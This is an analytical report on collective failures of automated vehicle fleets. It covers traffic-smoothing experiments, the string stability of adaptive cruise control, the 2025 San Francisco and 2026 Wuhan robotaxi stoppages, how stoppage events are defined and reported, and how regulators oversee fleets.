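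Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, repeated the experiment in Arizona on a 260-metre ring with 21 or 22 cars. They controlled the speed of one car and told the other drivers to close any gaps, so that nobody else would smooth the traffic. The controlled car held roughly the average speed. It let the gap in front grow when the car ahead sped up and let it shrink when that car braked, so the wave was much weaker behind it.

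The table compares the period when the wave first appeared with the best period under control.

| Run | Who set the car's speed | Spread of speeds | Fuel use | Hard braking | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A program, with a target chosen by the researchers | −80.8% | −42.5% | −98.6% | +14.1% |
| B | A trained human driver | −49.5% | −22.1% | −76.2% | +9.8% |
| C | A program that estimated the target itself | −54.7% | −28.1% | −74.4% | −2.5% |

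Choosing the best period makes the results look better, and each method had only one run. The increase in cars per hour is especially doubtful because, in run A, the figure rose from 2,085 in the best period to 2,133 after the researchers switched the program off. The smoothing is better supported, because the wave came back when control ended.

Run A also shows how sensitive traffic can be to the target speed of one car. At 7.5 metres per second, the cars braked hard 0.12 times per kilometre. When the researchers raised the target to 8, a change of less than 2 km/h, the controlled car kept catching up with the traffic and the rate rose to 2.5. A software update could change a similar setting throughout a fleet, and each car would still pass a test on an empty road.

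### How a small dip in speed grows

A line of cars is *string stable* if a disturbance to the first car has shrunk by the time it reaches the last. *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (Gunter, Gloudemans et al., 2019) tested this for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed or a set gap to the car ahead. The leader of an eight-car line slowed from 50 to 44 mph. Seven identical cars followed with their cruise control set to the smallest gap, and each slowed more than the one before. The last dropped below 25 mph, the minimum at which its system worked, and its driver had to take over.

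A dip in speed that grows from 6 to 25 mph over seven cars grows by an average of 22.6% per car, since 6 × 1.226⁷ is about 25. At that rate, the first follower slows by 7.4 mph, which is 1.4 mph more than the leader, a difference a tester would hardly notice. The eleventh follower would have to stop. If each car slowed 10% less than the one ahead, the seventh would slow by only 2.9 mph.

The researchers tested seven 2018 models from two makes, mostly in pairs, over more than 1,200 miles of driving. They fitted each model's behaviour to an equation for its acceleration. Leaving out a delay for the sensors, it is

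acceleration = *k*₁(*s* − *s*₀ − *Tv*) + *k*₂(*v*₁ − *v*).

Here *s* is the gap to the car ahead, *s*₀ the gap at a standstill, *T* the extra gap in seconds, *v* the car's speed and *v*₁ the speed of the car ahead. The constants *k*₁ and *k*₂ set how strongly the car reacts to a wrong gap and to a difference in speed. A car following this equation does not amplify a small speed oscillation of any frequency if

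*k*₁*T*² + 2*k*₂*T* ≥ 2.

With the fitted values, the left side of the condition is between 0.30 and 0.89 for all seven models at their closest and widest settings. The sensor delay makes the condition harder to meet. Gunter and colleagues, who included the delay, judged all seven models to be string unstable at both settings.

The length of the line affects the result of a test. In simulations of the same 6 mph dip, the worst car model's cruise control failed in lines of more than four cars. The best coped with up to 15, and all failed in longer lines. The worst model could therefore have passed a road test with four cars.

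A tester can find this kind of collective failure with only two cars by measuring how much the second car amplifies the first car's movements. But the fitted equation underestimated the slowdown in a real line of cars, predicting that the last car would slow to about 33 mph when it actually fell below 25. The researchers tested only one of the seven car models in a real line, so the conclusions about the other six depend on the equation.

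A string-unstable system amplifies some disturbances, but not necessarily all. In *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) tested a 2015 electric car and found its system unstable, but calculated that moderately long lines would still damp some disturbances. Human drivers also amplify disturbances, and the 2018 systems may still do better than people. Newer systems may behave differently.

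Robotaxis have to follow other cars, so an assessor could run the same test on them. The test matters most where many robotaxis drive in a row, for example when they leave a depot. A learned driving policy has no *k*₁ or *k*₂ to read, and it may respond differently to gentle and sharp braking. The assessor would therefore have to try dips in speed of several depths and durations, then check the result with a long line of real cars.

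### One hundred cars on Interstate 24

The ring experiments led to a much larger trial near Nashville, Tennessee, during five morning rush hours in November 2022. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) describes it as the largest open-highway experiment with automated vehicles up to then. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains that a central server sent target speeds over the mobile network to 100 cars of three makes. A controller in each car combined the target with the car's sensor readings and overrode the standard cruise control. Human drivers steered.

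The server in this experiment sent instructions to many cars, much like a robotaxi operator's system, and had a similar problem with old data. Its commercial traffic feed was about three minutes late, so it estimated current conditions with the help of reports that the cars sent every second. Cars that choose routes using the same late feed can crowd onto the same roads. Here, the delay could have led the server to send cars the wrong speeds for the traffic ahead.

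Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, analysed one of the 100 cars as it drove through a single stop-and-go wave on 16 November. Cameras along the motorway tracked the vehicles around it. The researchers compared the variance of speeds up to 1,400 metres ahead of the car with the variance behind it.

| Distance behind the car included in the comparison | Change in speed variance |
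|---|---|
| Up to 200 m | −58% |
| Up to 600 m | −52% |
| Up to 1,000 m | −22% |
| Up to 1,400 m | +5% |

The smoothing was strong for about twice the length of the Arizona ring and then faded. The ring experiment had correctly shown the effect, but not how far it would extend on an open road, where controlled cars were only about 1–3% of the traffic and other drivers could change lanes. The result comes from one wave in one lane. Waves also change as they travel, so some of the smoothing attributed to the car may have happened anyway.

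During the trial, the controlled car's radar stopped detecting the car ahead several times, which could happen on a bend or a slope. If the software kept using the last measured speed, it could underestimate how fast traffic was moving, and the car would fall too far behind for the radar to detect the car ahead again. Hayat and colleagues prevented this by making the software assume a steadily growing gap, which let the car speed up until it caught up. Without such a correction, every car in a fleet could fall behind in the same way on the same bend.

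Other cars in the trial used speed controllers trained by reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (2024) reports that these smoothed traffic in simulation and on the road. *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a secondhand summary of a post by the Berkeley researchers, reports energy savings of 15–20% around the controlled cars. That figure needs checking against the original analysis. The week is also hard to treat as a single test of one system, because the design allowed the team to choose each day's controller using the previous day's data.

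Later work on the same motorway has not repeated the trial with controlled cars. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025) describes software, trained as a group of cooperating agents, that sets the speed limits on electronic signs. The software has been deployed in real traffic, but drivers can ignore the limits it sets.

The newest follow-up, *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026), estimates how much pollution smoother traffic could avoid. It uses more than 500,000 vehicle paths generated from nine weeks of rush-hour recordings in 2024. The researchers left out days with major disruptions, such as several closed lanes. This suits a study of everyday emissions, but a fleet assessor would be most interested in the disrupted days.

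These experiments concern speed along a road that each driver had already chosen. The main lesson for a robotaxi fleet is that a few cars can change the traffic behind them without blocking it. Badly tuned cars could do harm in the same way, as happened on the ring with the higher target speed.

### Navigation apps and side streets

The closest everyday parallel to a fleet with shared routing is a navigation app, because it gives many drivers the same travel times and can offer them all the same shortcut. *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) argues that apps have greatly increased traffic on residential streets that were not designed for it. It lists harms including noise, road damage, danger outside schools and jams that hinder access to hospitals. Its evidence is press coverage, including a 2017 *New York Times* article. *Socially-Aware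 Evaluation Framework for Transportation* (2021) cites Macfarlane's *IEEE Spectrum* article "Your Navigation App Is Making Traffic Unmanageable".

The complaint is plausible because side streets normally carry so little traffic. If a main road carries 6,000 cars an hour and a parallel residential street carries 60, an app that diverts 3% of the main road's drivers sends 180 more cars an hour down the side street. Hardly anyone on the main road would notice the change, but traffic on the side street would quadruple.

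Complaints alone do not show how much of the traffic an app caused. Drivers looked for shortcuts before apps existed, and traffic may have grown for other reasons. A convincing measurement needs traffic counts from before and after the app started suggesting the street, the share of drivers who were following the app, and counts from a similar street that it did not suggest.

*The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) cites earlier research that found traffic moving from highways to local streets. Its own results come from simulations of Florence, Milan and Rome with different shares of drivers using navigation services. In light traffic, the services reduced carbon dioxide emissions. In heavy traffic, they reduced emissions when few drivers used them, but the benefit shrank as more drivers did, and in some cases the services increased emissions. This agrees with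 the simple herding example, where a small group following the same feed did little harm.

*Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (2023) gives a similar warning based on a mathematical model. In one outcome, some traffic cannot enter the network and a queue builds up at the entrance. Both studies support the mechanism, but neither measures it on real streets.

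Robotaxis would concentrate on a shortcut more than the same number of app users, because every car takes the route its software selects. If half of app users ignore a suggestion, 100 robotaxis have the same effect as 200 app users. But apps guide millions of drivers, while the largest robotaxi fleets have a few thousand cars. A robotaxi operator can also remove a street from its whole fleet's routes overnight, and it knows exactly where its cars went.

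An operator could use this control to get much better evidence than exists for apps. It could have its cars avoid a certain street on randomly chosen weekdays, and the city could count traffic there every day. Suppose the fleet adds 20 cars an hour and the hourly count has a day-to-day standard deviation of 30. About 36 days of each kind, or a little over 14 weeks, would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The city should also count traffic on neighbouring streets, because the diverted cars may use them instead.

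### Putting a whole fleet under stress

None of these experiments deliberately put a whole driverless fleet under stress, for example by cutting off the mobile network for every car at once or giving remote staff more requests than they could answer. In the ring and motorway trials, people sat in the controlled cars and the researchers changed only the cars' speed.

Part of such a test would fit on a closed site with a few streets and junctions. If each answer takes half a minute, as in the earlier queue model, and each car makes a request after every three minutes of driving, one assistant can keep up with seven cars. With 30 cars, the time from request to answer would settle at about 12 minutes, and about 24 cars would be standing still at a time. An operator could therefore create a severe overload with 30 cars and one assistant instead of waiting for a citywide power cut.

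The assessor could then check for problems that the queue model leaves out, such as waiting cars blocking an exit that another car needs, or the assistant freeing cars in an order that does not clear the junction. Hired drivers could supply the human traffic, and one of them could drive an ambulance through the site to measure its delay. If each run took half an hour, the 59 clean runs required in the simulation protocol would take about 30 hours, though the result would hold only for the conditions on that site.

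A small test changes some of the conditions it is meant to measure. One assistant handling 30 cars has a more erratic workload than 70 assistants handling 3,000, and thirty phones' worth of data will not overload a mobile network. Queues on a closed site also cannot spread into the surrounding city. The assessor could measure how the cars and staff behave on the site, then use those measurements in the city simulation in place of assumed values.

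## What happened when deployed fleets stopped or jammed

A power cut, a system failure and a holiday crowd have each come close to a stress test of a whole driverless fleet, with real cars, staff and traffic at full scale. These events make poor experiments because nobody planned the measurements and the operators keep most of the data private.

| Event | Apparent trigger | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
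| San Francisco, 2021 (Waymo) | Restrictions on a neighbouring street | Collective misrouting |
| San Francisco, 2022–2023 (Cruise) | Lost or slow data connections | Shared-cause stops |
| San Francisco, 20 December 2025 (Waymo) | Power cut | Shared-cause stop, followed by some mutual blocking |
| Austin, 1 March 2026 (Waymo) | Not established | One car, so not a collective failure |
| Wuhan, 31 March 2026 (Apollo Go) | Disputed | Shared-cause stop |
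| San Francisco, 4 July 2026 (Waymo) | Holiday crowds | Probably a mixture |

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

On the Saturday before Christmas, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo gave its account to the California Public Utilities Commission on 30 January 2026. The city replied two weeks later in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency prepared with the police, fire and emergency departments. A San Francisco Standard article, reposted by Lightsource, also reports the first complaint to 311, the city's non-emergency line.

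| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12 noon | First dark traffic lights detected | Waymo |
| 2.20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and find a Waymo car in the way | SFMTA |
| About 2.30 pm | First 311 complaint about a stalled Waymo car | Lightsource |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| About 5 pm | Requests for remote help surge | Waymo |
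| 5.28 pm | City staff ask Waymo to move a car that is blocking an ambulance | SFMTA |
| About 5.55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service | Waymo |
| 6 to 8 pm | Most public reports of stopped cars | SFMTA |

The immediate problem was the queue for remote help described earlier, in which cars at dark traffic lights waited for an assistant to confirm that they could go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, posted three days after the outage, explains that the company introduced these confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment. They had worked during smaller outages. A certifier who relied on those outages would have been misled, because they evidently did not overload the queue.

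Before Waymo had given any explanation, Smith speculated that the mobile network had failed, that the cars had rejected the assistants' suggestions, or that the company had managed its queue badly. Waymo's account suggests there was a backlog, but doesn't show whether poor management made it worse. A complete network failure is unlikely, because over 96% of the long stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

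Waymo told the commission that its cars had no notable problems in the first hours. One car stalled at the substation and another was reported stalled at about 2.30 pm, which doesn't disprove Waymo's account for a fleet of hundreds. But they were early warnings, and Waymo kept carrying passengers for more than three hours after them.

Suspending the service did not clear the streets. Cars still had to cross junctions without power to reach a parking place or depot, and some depots had lost power too. This may explain why most reports came after the suspension, although people may also have waited before complaining.

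### How large the San Francisco stoppage was

Waymo reported 1,593 stops of at least two minutes among the 829 cars it had in the affected area at any time between noon and 11 pm, an average of about two per car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, both describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, counting each stop as a separate car.

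Waymo also said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Even if every long stop had happened at a different dark signal, more than three-quarters of the crossings would have involved no long stop. Waymo's claim that its cars handled the vast majority of situations could therefore be true even if the disruption was serious, because one car stopped in a junction can hold up a street no matter how many others get through.

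The average duration of the stops is missing. The average number of stopped cars equals the rate of new stops multiplied by their average duration. Suppose that 1,000 of the 1,593 stops (an invented share) began between 5 and 8 pm. If they lasted three minutes on average, about 17 cars would have been stopped at any moment. An average of ten minutes would give 56 cars, and thirty minutes would give 167. According to SFCTA, Waymo's representatives declined to tell a city hearing in March how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

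### Harm, and where the accounts differ

In the longest documented delay to an emergency vehicle, an ambulance arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo car blocked it near Natoma Street and 7th Street. Dispatchers sent the ambulance out at 5.14 pm, and staff called Waymo at 5.28 pm and again at 5.55 pm. SFMTA doesn't report what happened to the patient.

Waymo cars also got in the way of firefighters at two fires. At the substation, the first crew had to move a Waymo car to let other units in. At a fire near Grant Avenue, the first unit arrived within four minutes, but a Waymo car blocked another unit on its way to help. The city had sent operators two messages asking them to avoid the area. A dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo 21 minutes after the first message.

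SFMTA found seven reports of Waymo cars blocking public transport vehicles, delaying one of them by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers also lost time on 31 calls they made to Waymo's hotline between about 3 and 8 pm. Those calls took 2 hours and 36 minutes in total, and one staff member spent 53 minutes of that on the line. Dispatchers received 3,978 calls to 911 that day, compared with an average of 2,785, and the large majority had nothing to do with automated cars.

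The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing, repeats the figures of 31 calls and 53 minutes but gets two details slightly wrong. It says the whole 53 minutes was spent on hold, but SFMTA wrote that most of it was. It also says Waymo's cars ultimately completed their trips and returned to their depot, but Waymo reported that staff had to retrieve the cars in just under 4% of the stops. A spokesperson later told KQED that there were 62 retrievals, and SFCTA counts at least 63.

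Waymo and the city also disagree about how often emergency workers had to move the cars. Waymo knew of two cases, while SFMTA found at least four in which first responders documented moving automated vehicles. Workers may not have told Waymo about every car they moved.

Waymo's count includes stops unrelated to dark traffic lights, and some of the cars that staff retrieved had parked out of the way, so 1,593 shouldn't be treated as a measure of the traffic Waymo caused. The evidence about the ambulance, the fires and the phone calls comes from the city's own records, so these problems don't weaken it.

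The larger dispute is about how much of the congestion the robotaxis caused. Waymo said the main contributors were the scale of the outage and the number of disabled traffic lights. SFMTA agrees that it is difficult to separate the fleet's effect from the power cut's, but is more concerned about what a larger fleet might do in a larger emergency. Waymo told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's current rulemaking. That is hard to accept after a 40-minute ambulance delay, even if another regulator might be better placed to deal with it.

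### What Waymo changed

Waymo's software remedies are a blackout warning that reduces the cars' requests for help and an alert for sudden surges. At the March hearing, company representatives also described better training for hotline staff, a system for ranking urgent problems, and an improved ability to add staff during major incidents, but they gave no staff numbers. The fire and emergency departments wanted their "avoid the area" messages to feed directly into Waymo's software. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response programme, said he couldn't commit to that at the hearing.

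Reducing requests for help addresses the cause of the queue, but cars that ask less often may also drive into a dark junction when they should have waited. To let an assessor check both effects, Waymo could replay the 7,000 crossings from that Saturday with its new software and report how often the cars would still ask for help and how often they would come too close to another vehicle. The overload threshold from the earlier queue model, recalculated with Waymo's real staffing and answer times, could serve as the pass mark for help requests.

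The hotline needs separate testing because it had failed before, in an emergency where a better rule for dark traffic lights would not have helped. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers called it five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone, but got no effective response until the mayor sent a text message.

The stops during the power cut mainly had shared causes, as the cars all faced dark traffic lights and relied on the same pool of remote staff. Smith also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in images from the scene, which probably prolonged some of the stops, though the published data don't show how many.

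### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Police in Wuhan, in central China, began receiving calls at 8.57 pm about Apollo Go cars that had stopped in the road, according to HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*. In a bulletin, the police gave "system failure" as a preliminary finding, without saying which system. They said passengers had got out safely, nobody was hurt and the investigation was continuing.

The number of cars that stopped is uncertain. A Reuters report carried by The Standard attributes the figure of at least 100 to a traffic police officer in a video, while Carscoops reports around 200. 星岛头条's *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026) puts the city's Apollo Go fleet at about 400 cars, and Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* puts it at more than 1,000. Depending on which figures are right, between roughly a tenth and half of the fleet stopped.

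That share matters to a certifier because, if only a tenth of the cars stopped, the others were either off the road or protected by something. They might have used a different part of the mobile network or a different software version. If the operator can identify the difference, it could use it to limit the next failure.

Some passengers were stuck in stationary cars on elevated roads. One man told reporters that lorries were speeding past on both sides and that the emergency button brought no help. After nearly two hours, his car drove itself to the side of the road, which shows that it could still move. Another passenger's car warned of a fault, drove on for more than ten minutes and then stopped.

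Reports also conflict over collisions. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照* describes several rear-end crashes. Infobae's *China vuelve a conceder permisos para 'robotaxis' tras incidente en Wuhan* (2026), a report from the Spanish news agency EFE, states that there were no accidents. The police bulletin ruled out injuries, but published summaries of it don't mention collisions. A few minor crashes would be compatible with the police account but not with EFE's.

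### Two explanations for Wuhan

Press accounts offer two main explanations. One, reported in 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), is that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a "minimal risk" strategy that stopped them where they were. The article, published by the technology channel of a Chinese news portal, names no source for this. Customer service staff had also blamed the network when passengers called, but they may have been passing on a standard answer.

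NOWnews, citing Nikkei Asia and Reuters, reports a different preliminary finding, that Baidu engineers had ordered the cars to stop while driving so they could collect data. Carscoops attributes the same claim to one unnamed source. One passenger's recollection that their car drove for ten minutes with a warning fits a gradual loss of service somewhat better than a single order to stop, but one person's account is not enough to decide between the two.

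Both explanations describe a shared cause, but they require different tests. To check the first, an assessor could disconnect cars on a fast road and see whether they pull over without help. To check the second, the assessor would have to examine who can send a command to the whole fleet, whether a second person must approve it, and whether a car will refuse an order to stop in a live lane. Cars that passed the disconnection test could still obey a bad command.

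Baidu suspended the Wuhan service the next day, and the authorities later stopped issuing new robotaxi licences. The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reports that licensing restarted gradually after an industry-wide safety review ended in late June. Residents had seen Apollo Go cars on Wuhan's streets since early July, some with safety drivers. On 3 August, 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reported that customers in three districts could call cars again.

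FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), from a small Chinese site, describes a limited return to service in outlying districts, avoiding the busy centre. Users in one district completed trips, while those in another waited a long time without getting a car. In April, a city transport official had promised to publish the findings and the corrections. In early September, the site reported that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed. Regulators may have seen better evidence during their review, but an outside assessor cannot treat the return to service as proof of a repair.

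### San Francisco, 4 July 2026

San Francisco's Independence Day jam had a different trigger. It reportedly involved large crowds, a *geofence* (a software boundary that keeps cars out of an area), robotaxis with flat batteries, and tow trucks stuck in the same traffic as the cars they had come to collect. KQED reports that Bilal Mahmood, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, submitted a letter of inquiry about the breakdown. Any classification of the jam is provisional without a timeline or a count of stopped cars.

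Collective misrouting followed by a shared-cause stop seems most likely. A geofence changes the routes of every car at once, so cars that would have spread over the closed streets could collect at its edge. Cars held there for hours could then run low on charge together. A car with a flat battery, unlike one waiting at a traffic light that has lost power, can't move when a remote assistant answers.

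Tow trucks are a shared resource, just as remote assistants are. Suppose an operator has to collect 30 cars with five trucks, and each recovery takes 40 minutes. Collecting them all takes four hours. If the jam doubles the time for each recovery, the work takes eight hours, and the stranded cars prolong the jam. An operator could reduce this risk by sending cars to charge well before a large event, or by placing trucks at several points around the area before the streets fill up.

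Waymo's remedies for the December failure give its cars information about power cuts, which would not necessarily help a car with a flat battery. Regulators who check only whether an operator has fixed its most recent failure could miss other kinds of failure.

### Older cases and a single car in Austin

Cruise, which has since ended its robotaxi service, had similar trouble years before the Wuhan failure. In June 2022, a group of its cars stopped together on Gough Street in San Francisco, reportedly after losing contact with a company server. In August 2023, about ten stopped in the city's North Beach district, and Cruise blamed a music festival for overloading the mobile network. In each case, a shared cause appears to have stopped the cars.

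According to the California State Assembly's paper, the incidents in 2023 came within days of a decision that let Cruise expand its paid service to all hours. Cars blocked emergency workers and froze at junctions, and one collided with a fire engine. Cruise agreed with the state's Department of Motor Vehicles to halve its fleet. A smaller fleet means fewer cars to retrieve after a failure, but a lost connection could still stop all the remaining cars at once.

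The clearest case of misrouting occurred in 2021 without any breakdown, when Waymo test cars kept driving into a dead-end street in San Francisco, turning round and leaving. Waymo said restrictions on the next street required them to turn back. Each car followed a legal route, but so many took the same one that they became a nuisance. The Mission Street garage queues mentioned earlier are a more recent case of the same type, although those cars share a destination rather than a detour.

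On 1 March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance that was responding to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. KQED mentions the event in one sentence and gives no cause. Only one car was involved, so a good test of how it responded to emergency vehicles might have revealed the problem. The case still matters for judging harm because it shows that one car can obstruct an ambulance without a fleet-wide failure.

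### Why shared causes dominate the known cases

Most known cases are shared-cause stops, but the other kinds aren't necessarily rare. News outlets report a hundred stationary cars, but they usually don't report two cars that block each other for three minutes unless someone films them. Misrouting is even harder to notice when it adds a few seconds to each trip on a busy street, as in the earlier herding example.

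The list also omits outages that fleets handled successfully. Waymo says its cars coped with smaller outages, but hasn't published the number and size of those outages or how many cars were involved. Without those figures, nobody can calculate how often a power cut leads to a fleet failure. News reports alone would make failure seem almost certain, while an operator's list of uneventful outages could make the risk seem negligible if most of them cut power to only two or three junctions.

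### What the official definitions count

A more systematic record would reduce this bias, but California's two main measures count different things. The Public Utilities Commission defines a *stoppage event* as a stop of 120 seconds or more in which the car cannot proceed without outside assistance. The Department of Motor Vehicles defines an *immobilization* as a stop in an active lane after which someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, either in person or remotely.

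| What happens | Stoppage event? | Immobilization? |
|---|---|---|
| A car waits 90 seconds at a dark light for an answer, then drives on | No | No |
| A car blocks a junction for 25 minutes until an answer arrives, then drives on | Yes | No |
| A car stops in a lane for an hour until a truck tows it away | Yes | Yes |
| A car parks at the kerb, cannot continue, and staff collect it | Yes | No |
| A human driver's car breaks down in a junction for 25 minutes | No | No |

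The apparent severity of a disruption depends heavily on the measure used. The December power cut produced 1,593 stoppage events but only about 62 retrievals, some of them of cars parked outside the flow of traffic. The number of immobilizations would therefore be at most about one twenty-fifth of the number of stoppage events. It would leave out most of the cars that waited at dark traffic lights, however long they waited, so an operator could truthfully report few immobilizations after an evening of severe disruption.

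Stoppage events have the opposite weakness, because they include cases such as a car waiting slightly over two minutes in a harmless place. Some cars may also not have needed the help they received. It would still be practical for experts to review all 1,593 events. At ten minutes each, this would take one person about 266 hours, or less than seven working weeks. Reviewing a random sample of 200 would take about four days and would estimate the share that occurred at dark traffic lights to within about seven percentage points.

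Neither count identifies mutual blocking. If four robotaxis block one another and each needs help, the operator could record four stoppage events without recording that they are connected. An assessor would need each car's position and intended path to draw the wait-for graph. Immobilization reports must state whether several of the manufacturer's cars were immobilized simultaneously. This is useful, but two cars can be immobilized at the same time on opposite sides of a city without blocking each other.

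### Who can see the data

Waymo voluntarily released its three main figures for December but still claims confidentiality for the stoppage data in its quarterly reports. SFMTA therefore cannot see how long the stops lasted or where they happened. It wants the data to plan for emergencies, for instance to learn whether cars tend to stop near a fire station. Waymo wants the commission to keep judging confidentiality claims through its existing process.

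Some operating data, such as the number of remote staff a company needs per car, may have commercial value. There is a weaker case for keeping the time and place of a stop on a public street secret, since anyone there could record them. A complete list might reveal where a company concentrates its service, but the regulator could delay publication by some weeks or give the exact locations only to emergency planners.

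Confidentiality also prevents a comparison between stoppages during the outage and those on an ordinary day. SFMTA identified 42 reported incidents with automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight on 20 December, and six on the previous Saturday. During the December outage, there were about 38 stoppage events for every reported incident. At the same ratio, six incidents would imply about 230 stoppage events on an ordinary Saturday. The real number could be far higher or lower, because people may report a stalled car more readily during an emergency. Waymo could replace this guess by publishing its stoppage count for that Saturday.

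### What city records miss

San Francisco's count of 42 incidents is based on calls to 311 and 911 and on reports from fire department leaders and public transport operators. SFMTA combined calls about the same incident and excluded general complaints without a location. About a quarter of the reports mention several automated vehicles. The agency warns that the total is too low, because drivers, dispatchers and firefighters put their main work before record-keeping.

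*Capture–recapture*, a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations from two samples, gives a rough idea of how many incidents might be missing. SFMTA attributes 32 incidents to 311 calls and 13 to the other three channels. The sum, 45, is three more than the 42 separate incidents, so presumably up to three appear in two channels. If the channels found incidents independently, three matches would suggest a total of about 32 × 13/3, or 139.

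Three matches are far too few for a reliable estimate, and the channels are not independent. Bus drivers notice cars on bus routes, while residents notice cars outside their homes, so the lists would overlap little even if together they were nearly complete. The city could get a much better estimate by matching its records car by car with the operator's, if the operator shared them.

Under-reporting also varies by time and place. In a January 2023 letter quoted in the California State Assembly's paper, San Francisco's transportation authority said that most reported stops happened late at night, when few people were around to notice them. The stops lasted from minutes to hours. Many people would also not think to call 911 about a stationary car. An increase in reports could therefore mean that more cars are stopping, that the fleet has begun driving at busier hours, or that residents have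 learned where to complain.

Austin's transport department publishes a database of incidents with automated vehicles, based on reports from city staff and the public. Outsiders can use it more easily than California's confidential filings, and its descriptions can reveal kinds of failure that a collision database omits. But like San Francisco's logs, it includes only problems that someone noticed and reported. It is therefore better for finding cases to investigate than for comparing operators, unless the analyst also knows how many miles each operator's cars drove and how likely people were to report them.

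Until recently, California's Department of Motor Vehicles knew of immobilizations only from social media and news reports, according to the California State Assembly's paper. San Francisco officials had flagged dozens of reports of stalled robotaxis before the state allowed the expansion in 2023, according to Fortune. The officials had identified a real problem, but nobody could have calculated a stall rate from their warnings.

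### The missing comparison with human drivers

Crash researchers can compare robotaxis with human drivers because police and insurers record crashes of both. Human drivers also block junctions, double-park and break down, but nobody records every such stop that lasts two minutes. The definition of a stoppage event is also hard to apply to them, since a confused human driver has no remote assistant to ask.

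A rough rate for December suggests the gap was large. At the fleet's average of about eight miles per car per hour, 829 cars would drive about 73,000 miles in 11 hours. That is one long stop every 46 miles. The cars spent only part of that time in the affected area, so the true interval was probably shorter. Human drivers rarely get stuck for two minutes that often, although some of Waymo's stops were ordinary waits in traffic that a human driver would also have made.

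A city could use cameras at a sample of junctions to compare how often driverless and human-driven vehicles block them. For every vehicle that stands in a junction for more than two minutes, staff would record whether a person was driving and how many vehicles it held up. They would also count the vehicles of each type that passed through, so that they could calculate a rate for each. The cameras would need backup power, because the comparison matters most during a power outage.

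Analysts could use bus positions to study past events. For the December power cut, they could compare bus delays on streets with dark traffic lights and stopped robotaxis against delays on similar streets where the lights were dark but no robotaxis had stopped. The comparison would be imperfect, since robotaxis may have stopped where traffic was already worst. With the exact time of each stop, analysts could check whether the buses slowed down before or after the robotaxi blocked the street.

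## What regulators require and how a fleet safety case is built

Analysts of past stoppages often lack records of when and where each stop happened and how long it lasted. A regulator could require operators to hand over these records. It could also refuse to let a fleet grow until the operator has shown that a larger one won't block the streets. Its power to do either depends on whether the law covers the vehicle, the company that runs it, or the fleet as a whole.

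### Vehicle, operator or fleet

| Regime | What it mainly approves | The part that could reach a fleet |
|---|---|---|
| US federal safety standards | A vehicle design, which the manufacturer certifies itself | Recall of every car with a defect |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | A type of fully automated vehicle, and the manufacturer's safety management | Member states' own rules for local services |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The vehicle and the operator, separately | The operator's licence and the permit for a passenger service |
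| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | A manufacturer's deployment of its cars under stated conditions | Power to cut the number of cars in an area |
| California Public Utilities Commission | A company's passenger service | Conditions on the service, and reports of stoppages |

A recall suits a fault that every car has, but in a standoff between two working cars, there may be no defective part to recall. The California State Assembly paper describes a recall of three vehicles after a Pony AI test car crashed in October 2021. Small rounding errors could make a diagnostic program treat a trivial discrepancy as an error in the car's location. The driving system shut down, and the car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds.

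The EU regulation requires the approval authority to examine the driving system and audit how the manufacturer manages safety. It leaves local transport services to the member states, so a limit on the number of robotaxis in a city would have to come from national or local law.

The British Act comes closer to covering a fleet. It makes one company responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives, and provides for a separate licence for operators of vehicles with nobody in charge on board. The licensed operator has general responsibility for detecting and dealing with problems during a journey, which would include a car stuck at a junction. Before granting a permit for a passenger service, the national authority must consult the traffic authorities and emergency services likely to be affected. The Act leaves much of the detail to later regulations, which could still include a rule about many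 cars stopping together.

China's freeze on new robotaxi licences after the Wuhan failure limited growth while officials investigated, but it did not apply to cars already on the road.

### What California's safety case has to cover

California has the most detailed of these rules. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), which the state adopted in April 2026, sets out the conditions for commercial service. A manufacturer first tests with a safety driver and then without one. Each phase requires 50,000 miles for ordinary cars and 500,000 for heavy vehicles, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

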